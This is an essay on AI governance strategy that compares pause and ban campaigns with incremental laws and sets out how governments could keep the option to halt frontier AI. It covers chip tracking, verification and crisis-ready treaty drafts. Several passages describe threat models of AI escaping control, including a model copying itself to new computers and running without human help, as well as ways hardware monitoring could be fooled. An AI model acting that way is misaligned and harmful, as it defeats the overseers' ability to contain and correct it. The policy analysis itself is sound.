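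He proposes preparing for agreements that follow a shock. His model is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which dealt with one danger from one country and had American, Chinese and Russian support. Agreements after a shock are made in a hurry, so he wants researchers to write short proposals that can stand alone and that tired leaders could adopt late at night. He also wants someone to brief likely mediators, such as Switzerland and Qatar, beforehand. He admits that crisis diplomacy can go badly, as it did at Versailles in 1919, and that the Iran deal didn't last.

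Events since then fit his description fairly well. When Washington and Beijing started talking in September 2026, the leaders drove the process, and the most concrete result was a channel for reporting incidents. But he had also described the United States as uninterested in AI diplomacy beyond hard bargaining, and that has changed at least a little.

The advocates' reply, *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, answers one of his later posts, but the disagreement is much the same. It accuses him of granting that AI might cause human extinction but ignoring that possibility in his reasoning. It also says he assumes the political climate will stay roughly the same, whereas pause campaigners are betting that fear of AI will become widespread. Evidence from late 2026 suggests the campaigners are right so far, though public fear is still far from producing a signed treaty.

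Leicht also opposes building a mass movement. On his blog, *Threading the Needle*, he warns that the field is "summoning spirits it cannot control". People who hate AI because of jobs or electricity bills might win a pause that does nothing to prevent an AI takeover. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* considers a version of this worry, in which the resulting law has neither export controls nor limits on what companies do with models internally. A reader pointed out that Sanders's data-centre bill, a product of that kind of anger, would ban exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable safety laws, which answers the export-control half of the objection.

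### Do radical demands help moderate ones?

People who favor both strategies often say the two work together, because MIRI makes other advocates look reasonable by comparison. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect, and there is some research on it.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group working alongside another group, which was radical in some versions. They supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but not when it only had a radical agenda.

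That complicates the argument about MIRI, which has an extreme demand and conventional tactics. The experiments also measured how people felt just after reading a description, which is weak evidence of how Congress would vote.

Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted a London motorway in November 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The study had no comparison group of people who had missed the news, so the protest may not have caused the change. Greater support for a group also doesn't necessarily mean greater support for its policies.

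Radical tactics can also hurt the groups that use them. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found that extreme protests reduced support for the movement behind them. If one AI safety group staged such a protest, outsiders who don't distinguish between these groups might blame all of them.

A 1975 experiment by Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested something closer to asking for too much. They asked students to take young offenders on a trip to the zoo, and 17% agreed. When they first asked other students for two years of weekly counselling, which everyone refused, 50% then agreed to the zoo trip. The effect vanished when a different person made the smaller request, apparently because students were responding to a concession from the person asking. In AI politics, the large and small requests usually come from different organisations.

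So the research doesn't show that a radical demand helps a moderate one. It also doesn't rule out that a proposal starts to sound normal after people have heard it for years, because no short experiment could detect that.

### Backlash and credibility

Carlsmith lists several ways campaigning for restraint could do harm. A clumsy effort might provoke a backlash or make AI safety a partisan issue without making anyone safer.

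The full demand is more exposed to this. People from both parties signed the statement, but the bill came from two of the most left-wing members of Congress, and Sanders campaigns for it together with a national moratorium on data centres. By contrast, the first two bills in the table above each have sponsors from both parties. When an attacker targeted Sam Altman in 2026, AI safety groups condemned the violence, but Transformer reports that some opponents of AI celebrated it. Transformer suggests that an attack was foreseeable once people had warned of the danger without building a broad movement that could turn fear into political action.

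The comparison is closer on credibility. One reader of MIRI's strategy complained that MIRI predicts doom confidently but makes few predictions that anyone could check sooner. Another feared that if alignment research seemed to go well for a few years, nobody would listen to MIRI about anything else. A staff member replied that this would be fair, because people should trust MIRI less if it turns out to be wrong. The reply is honest, but it doesn't help other groups that would share the blame.

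Moderates take a different risk. If they say in public that they only want incident reports, but their private messages show they want a halt, opponents will say every modest bill is a trick. It seems safer to say openly that a reporting law is useful but not enough.

### Whether a weak law gets in the way of a strong one

MIRI fears ineffective compromises, and some advocates go further, saying that a weak law uses up the pressure for a strong one. The best historical example is the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Fallout in milk had frightened parents, and much of the protest ended once most of the fallout stopped. The superpowers then carried out more tests than before. A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature only in 1996 and is still not in force.

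American drug law is a milder case. Congress passed a weak law in 1906 and still passed a stronger one later, but not until 1938, after more than 100 deaths.

The test ban removed the visible part of the problem. A kill-switch law might similarly let voters believe that someone can always turn an AI system off. Incident reporting should have the opposite effect, because it would reveal failures that companies can now choose not to disclose. Advocates of a halt therefore have good reason to support reporting and whistleblower laws, and less reason to work on measures that mainly reassure the public.

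### Power and the price of waiting

Carlsmith's biggest worry about restraint is that it could put too much power in too few hands. Ordinary national regulation doesn't worry him much, because a regulator could permit or halt AI development without controlling the models, just as the Federal Aviation Administration can certify aircraft without building any. Audits and incident reports worry him even less.

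Enforcing limits on AI internationally could concentrate power, because there is no neutral regulator. Governments might merge their AI work into one giant project, or one country might use AI to gain military supremacy and impose the rules on everyone else. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several bodies and giving their powers an expiry date, but notes that an unrestrained race could also concentrate power. The Sanders–Casar bill raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because President Trump would nominate the first head of a department that could approve or block every advanced system.

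He also thinks advocates are too reluctant to admit that a slowdown could cost democracies their lead over authoritarian states. That risk is a strong objection to a halt that only one side observes, but hardly an objection to compulsory reporting.

Delaying superintelligence does harm even if everyone complies. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would end both, another year of delay is worthwhile for people alive today if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.75 percentage points, and for civilisation as a whole if it lowers that risk by more than 0.1 percentage points.

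If five years of research cut the risk from 50% to 20%, that would be 6 points a year, far above both limits. If the next ten years cut it only to 18%, that would be 0.2 points a year. At that rate, someone who cares about future generations should keep waiting, while someone who counts only the living should go ahead despite a 20% risk. Nick Bostrom, who considers the interests of the living and assumes a higher death rate, concludes that delaying more than a few years is rarely worth it for them. Carlsmith gives future generations much more weight and would wait longer.

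This is a problem for demands that set a very high bar for resuming development. Under the 2025 statement, the ban would stay until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe, even if progress toward agreement is slow. Its supporters can reply that with a looser test, companies could argue that they had already passed.

### Campaigns after the midterms

The election encouraged both camps. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original backer of the ban, wants Democrats to put a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda from the first day. Common Dreams reports that Hinton gives Congress "maybe a year" to act. Campaigners held a March Against AI Extinction in London. The House bill went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

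In the first week of December, a new group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign of at least $1 million to halt all frontier AI development, according to the Associated Press. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, says a pause would give Congress, which moves slowly, time to write good laws. He expects the opposition to give way suddenly because he thinks even people who want no limits can see that their position won't last.

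The group modeled itself on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. Hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York in June 1982, and the House passed a freeze resolution the following May by 278 votes to 149. The resolution was non-binding, the Senate rejected its version, and there was never a freeze. But President Reagan, who had opposed the campaign, signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Historians still argue about how much credit the marchers deserve.

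Advocates of smaller measures have more allies in Congress. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills. Trump has ruled out the compulsory licences for new models that the ban would require, but he might accept incident reporting. If he vetoes everything, as he threatened before the election, a reporting law will need votes from 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him, the same as a ban.

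## Keeping a later halt possible

Some people who think political will is missing today expect it to emerge later, perhaps after a disaster. By then a halt might be much harder to carry out, so they want governments to protect their ability to stop AI development, and they want the necessary laws and treaties written in advance.

Economists use "option value" for what it is worth to be able to make a choice later, when you know more. Here the choice is whether to restrain AI. A government that is unsure about the danger gains something by keeping that choice open, even if it never restrains anything. The chance of a later halt is

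chance that the will arrives × chance that a halt is still possible when it does.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the will to halt ever develops, and a 50% chance that a halt follows if it does. A halt is then 15% likely. If preparation raises the second chance to 80%, a halt becomes 24% likely. With the risks used in earlier examples (10% with restraint and 50% without), this lowers the overall risk by 3.6 percentage points. If the will to halt has only a 3% chance of developing, the same preparation lowers the risk by less than 0.4 points.

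### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) examines how the ability to halt AI development could disappear. (He works at MIRI and is not the Matthew Barnett who forecast a strong response to AI risk.) He asks whether major governments could still impose strong enough restrictions if they came to see further development as unacceptably dangerous. He has in mind restrictions like those in MIRI's draft treaty, which would let people keep using existing models.

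He sorts the threats into four groups and judges how easily governments could reverse each one. These are his main examples:

| Group | What could happen | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Untracked hardware | Chips spread to places governments can't find | Difficult |
| Untracked hardware | Many more factories learn to make advanced chips | Difficult |
| Untracked hardware | Someone finds a way to fool the monitoring | Possible |
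| Eroding compute limits | Better algorithms make dangerous models cheap to train | Almost impossible |
| Eroding compute limits | Developers learn to train one model across many small sites | Difficult |
| Dangerous models | A company trains one | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Its files leak, or the company publishes them | Almost impossible |
| Political obstacles | Society comes to depend on ever better AI | Difficult |
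| Political obstacles | AI companies gain more influence | Possible |
| Political obstacles | States refuse inspections | Possible |

Most AI computing power still sits in a fairly small number of large data centres, so governments could find most of it today. But that wouldn't help a halt much if the chips that stayed hidden were enough to train a dangerous model, even if they were a small share of the total.

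Better algorithms reduce the number of chips someone would need to hide. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and inspectors ignore groups of 16 or fewer, as in the MIRI draft. Then 16 chips could train an equally capable model after about eight years at the slow rate, or just over two at the fast rate.

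The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and "possible" doesn't mean likely. China or the United States could change its mind and accept inspections, but may never do so.

### Why a trained model is harder to contain

A company may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but it can run the finished model on a few. If one copy needs eight chips, 100,000 chips can run 12,500 copies. Inspectors have to watch large data centres to prevent the training, but they would have to watch almost every small cluster as well to prevent anyone from using the model afterwards.

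The files are also easy to move. The best openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Companies save many copies during ordinary training, which makes it even harder to prove that none is left. Barnett thinks a government would have to monitor the company's chips and guard against leaks from then on, and even that would fail if a copy had left before the monitoring began.

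He worries especially about models that can do AI research. Such a model could find better algorithms without a large training run that inspectors would notice, and restricting human researchers would no longer hold back progress. Companies might readily build one because its danger is less obvious than that of a model that can design a biological weapon.

Containment would be hardest if a dangerous model could copy itself to new computers and keep running without human help. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers shutting down the global internet or setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to disable electronics on the ground, though even those measures might not work.

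### Five cheap measures

Barnett recommends five measures that he thinks would cost relatively little now. By early December 2026, governments had started on parts of most of them:

| Measure | Progress |
|---|---|
| Find existing chips and track new ones | Congress is close to passing a tracking law for exported chips |
| Keep chipmaking in few hands | Export controls exist, and Congress may tighten them |
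| Develop ways to check what chips are doing | Early research and prototypes |
| Track what AI models can do | Reporting laws in some states, mostly voluntary arrangements at federal level |
| Build trust between the United States and China | Talks and a channel for reporting incidents |

The chip measures advanced furthest. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China, and the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of the better chips. None is law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

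On 30 November, Nvidia also said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can show where their chips are.

The best way to check a chip's location is to send it a signal and time the reply, according to CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University. Light travels about 1,500 km in five milliseconds, so a chip that replies within ten can't be farther away than that. CSET recommends physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It expects the system to produce useful leads about smuggling at a feasible cost, but warns that policymakers have given too little attention to its shortcomings.

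A system good enough to catch chip smugglers may not be good enough to verify a halt. Customs officers benefit from every lead, even if they miss many chips, but a government that has stopped its own companies needs to know that a rival hasn't hidden enough chips to overtake them.

The Chip Security Act may be even weaker. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require tracking and lets it choose among several methods. One of these is "periodic" inspection, which wouldn't have to be a surprise, so a smuggler could move chips back before the inspectors came. Rehman has no legal training, but both points follow from the wording, and Eastland's sources say the bills changed little before they went into the defence package.

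The law would also cover only chips that leave the United States. This suits a government that wants to keep its lead over China. For a joint halt, China would also need to know where the chips inside the United States are, and American data centres hold most of the world's AI chips. Barnett suggests sharing data-centre locations as an early step, but the published US–China commitments don't mention it.

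### Preparing for a crisis

A halt that is technically possible still needs political support. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, March 2026), a paper from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, argues that binding global rules may become possible only after a crisis. It says better summits won't help while the United States and China both put national advantage first. A crisis could change that by making inaction worse for both countries than cooperation.

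They imagine several kinds of crisis: AI failures that freeze financial markets, an autonomous weapon that picks the wrong target and starts a conflict, an attack with a pathogen AI helped design, or an AI system that escapes control. They then look at how governments responded to three past crises.

After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter rules for banks. All the major economies were suffering at once, experts broadly understood how the crisis had spread, and central banks already had emergency powers. But poorer countries had little say in the new rules.

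In May 2017, WannaCry, malicious software that locks files and demands a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but the attack led to little new international governance because no institution had the authority or a prepared plan.

COVID-19 did far more damage than WannaCry, but it still didn't lead to a strong international system. Governments argued about where the virus came from, experts became political targets, and the World Health Organization couldn't enforce anything.

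Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when the harm is undeniable and hits all the major powers equally, the public trusts the relevant experts, and an institution is already in place. July's attack on Hugging Face met few of these conditions. It mainly affected two American companies, nobody died, and no international body had the authority to respond, so it looks more like WannaCry than the financial crisis.

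An AI incident that met the conditions might still not bring a halt. The bank rules made banks safer without closing them, and Congress passed its main reform only in July 2010, almost two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Three cases are also too few to show how often crises lead to good rules, and the researchers admit that crises have not reliably done so.

### What to write in advance

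Their advice is to have as much as possible ready beforehand:

- **Treaty texts.** Governments should agree on the main obligations and wording now and leave the hardest questions, such as how to enforce them, until later. The text should come in separable parts, so that leaders can choose the ones that fit the crisis.
- **Triggers.** Governments should define in advance which events would activate emergency powers, such as the power to demand data from a company or temporarily restrict its operations.
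- **Institutes with a crisis mandate.** The public institutes that test AI models should have a formal role in emergencies, with teams of experts who can work across borders.

They offer the Kigali Amendment of 2016 as a precedent for preparing texts in advance. It extended the Montreal Protocol to another group of gases, and an American-led draft had been available for years. This is good evidence that a draft saves time once governments agree, but weaker evidence about crises, because no sudden disaster prompted the agreement.

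Triggers are easiest to write for visible harm, such as a number of deaths. A trigger like that would probably be clear, but the halt would come late. Ideally, a halt would begin before any harm, when a model first becomes able to cause a catastrophe. A trigger based on capabilities would probably come earlier but be open to dispute, because, according to Barnett, nobody can reliably turn test results into a level of risk.

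CAISI would need more independence to lead in a crisis, given that officials reportedly told it in June to stop publishing its evaluations.

After the midterms, Wiblin gave similar advice about American law. He thinks the days and weeks after a serious incident could be the most important ones in AI policy. He therefore wants many people to draft excellent legislation now, while they have time to think carefully, and to be ready to work 100-hour weeks when an incident happens. He still wants others to press for better policy today, because that would help directly and give them experience and relationships to use later.

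The chip bills show how legislation drafted in advance can benefit from a shock. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed from the defence bill. Lawmakers had been preparing the new bills for months when media reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a suspected Chinese spy. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes how the reports intensified calls for tighter limits, though the scandal had nothing to do with AI escaping control. The bills already had support from both parties, so they might have advanced anyway, but lawmakers did not have to start drafting them after the scandal broke.

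### What waiting could cost

Waiting makes sense only if political will grows faster than the ability to halt disappears. Suppose there is a 5% chance of enough will this year and a 30% chance in three years. If governments have a 20% chance of losing the ability each year, the chance that they still have it after three years is about half, and the chance of a halt then is about 15%. If they have a 50% chance of losing it each year, the chance of a halt in three years is under 4%, less than today's 5%.

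Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth. Barnett says the threats he describes have no clear points of no return, and governments may discover only afterwards that they have passed one. He therefore recommends acting early.

His five measures, however, mostly protect the parts of the option to halt that governments could recover later. They help to find chips, limit who can make them and build trust. None of them stops the two changes he considers almost impossible to reverse, which are better algorithms and the existence of dangerous models. Tracking what models can do might give a warning, but somebody would then have to hold a company back before it finished training. On Wiblin's timeline for automated AI research, that could become necessary within about a year.

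Governments may already have lost the easiest kind of halt, in which everyone is allowed to keep using existing models. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to build one that causes catastrophe directly, and this kind of halt works only if no existing model meets that definition. His plan assumes that none does, but OpenAI says its agents already do more work than its human researchers.

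Preparing for a halt can also provoke the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. Companies that oppose a halt also have a reason to fight the preparations, because a government needs much the same equipment to slow AI as to halt it.

### Bad laws and misused powers

A crisis may bring strong laws aimed at the wrong danger. If AI helps terrorists make a pathogen, Congress might restrict what the public can ask a model but leave companies free to train more powerful ones. Having carefully drafted bills ready reduces this risk, but AI companies can prepare bills too, and a panicked legislator who knows little about AI may not be able to tell a good bill from one that suits the companies.

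The tools for a halt could also serve other purposes. Barnett wants new chips to work only if their location can be verified. Whoever runs that system might use it to cut off a foreign rival or a company the president dislikes. China would then have even more reason to make its own chips, and if it did, the supply would no longer be concentrated in a few places that inspectors can watch. CSET suggests that an independent, certified organisation run the location system. That would help with conflicts of interest inside the United States but probably wouldn't reassure Beijing.

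Emergency powers carry a similar risk. The Trump administration acted against Anthropic's models in June without needing a new law, and a crisis statute would give a president more room to act this way. Wilkinson and colleagues want courts to limit these powers and governments to be open about using them. Such limits are easier to write before a disaster than in the week after it.

### Compared with pressing for restraint now

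People who press for restraint now don't have to rely on a crisis that is frightening enough to change politics but mild enough to leave time to respond. Wilkinson and colleagues call their own approach "explicitly second-best" and would prefer governments and companies to agree before anything goes wrong. But the most direct attempt at restraint, the Sanders–Casar bill, was unlikely to pass when it appeared, according to the Los Angeles Times, and Trump could veto it if it did pass.

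A bill that fails can still be a useful draft for later legislation. The Sanders–Casar bill defines superintelligence partly as a system capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A regulator would need a way to test for that capability before a system used it. Critics and supporters can work on this problem during hearings in 2027, and their work would be available to lawmakers after the next incident.

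The two strategies compete mainly for people and money. Preparing for a later opening deserves more of both if AI research will depend on humans for several more years. If companies are about to automate that research, even a perfect treaty text and a good chip register would probably come too late, and delaying the training of the next models by even a few months would do more to keep a halt possible.
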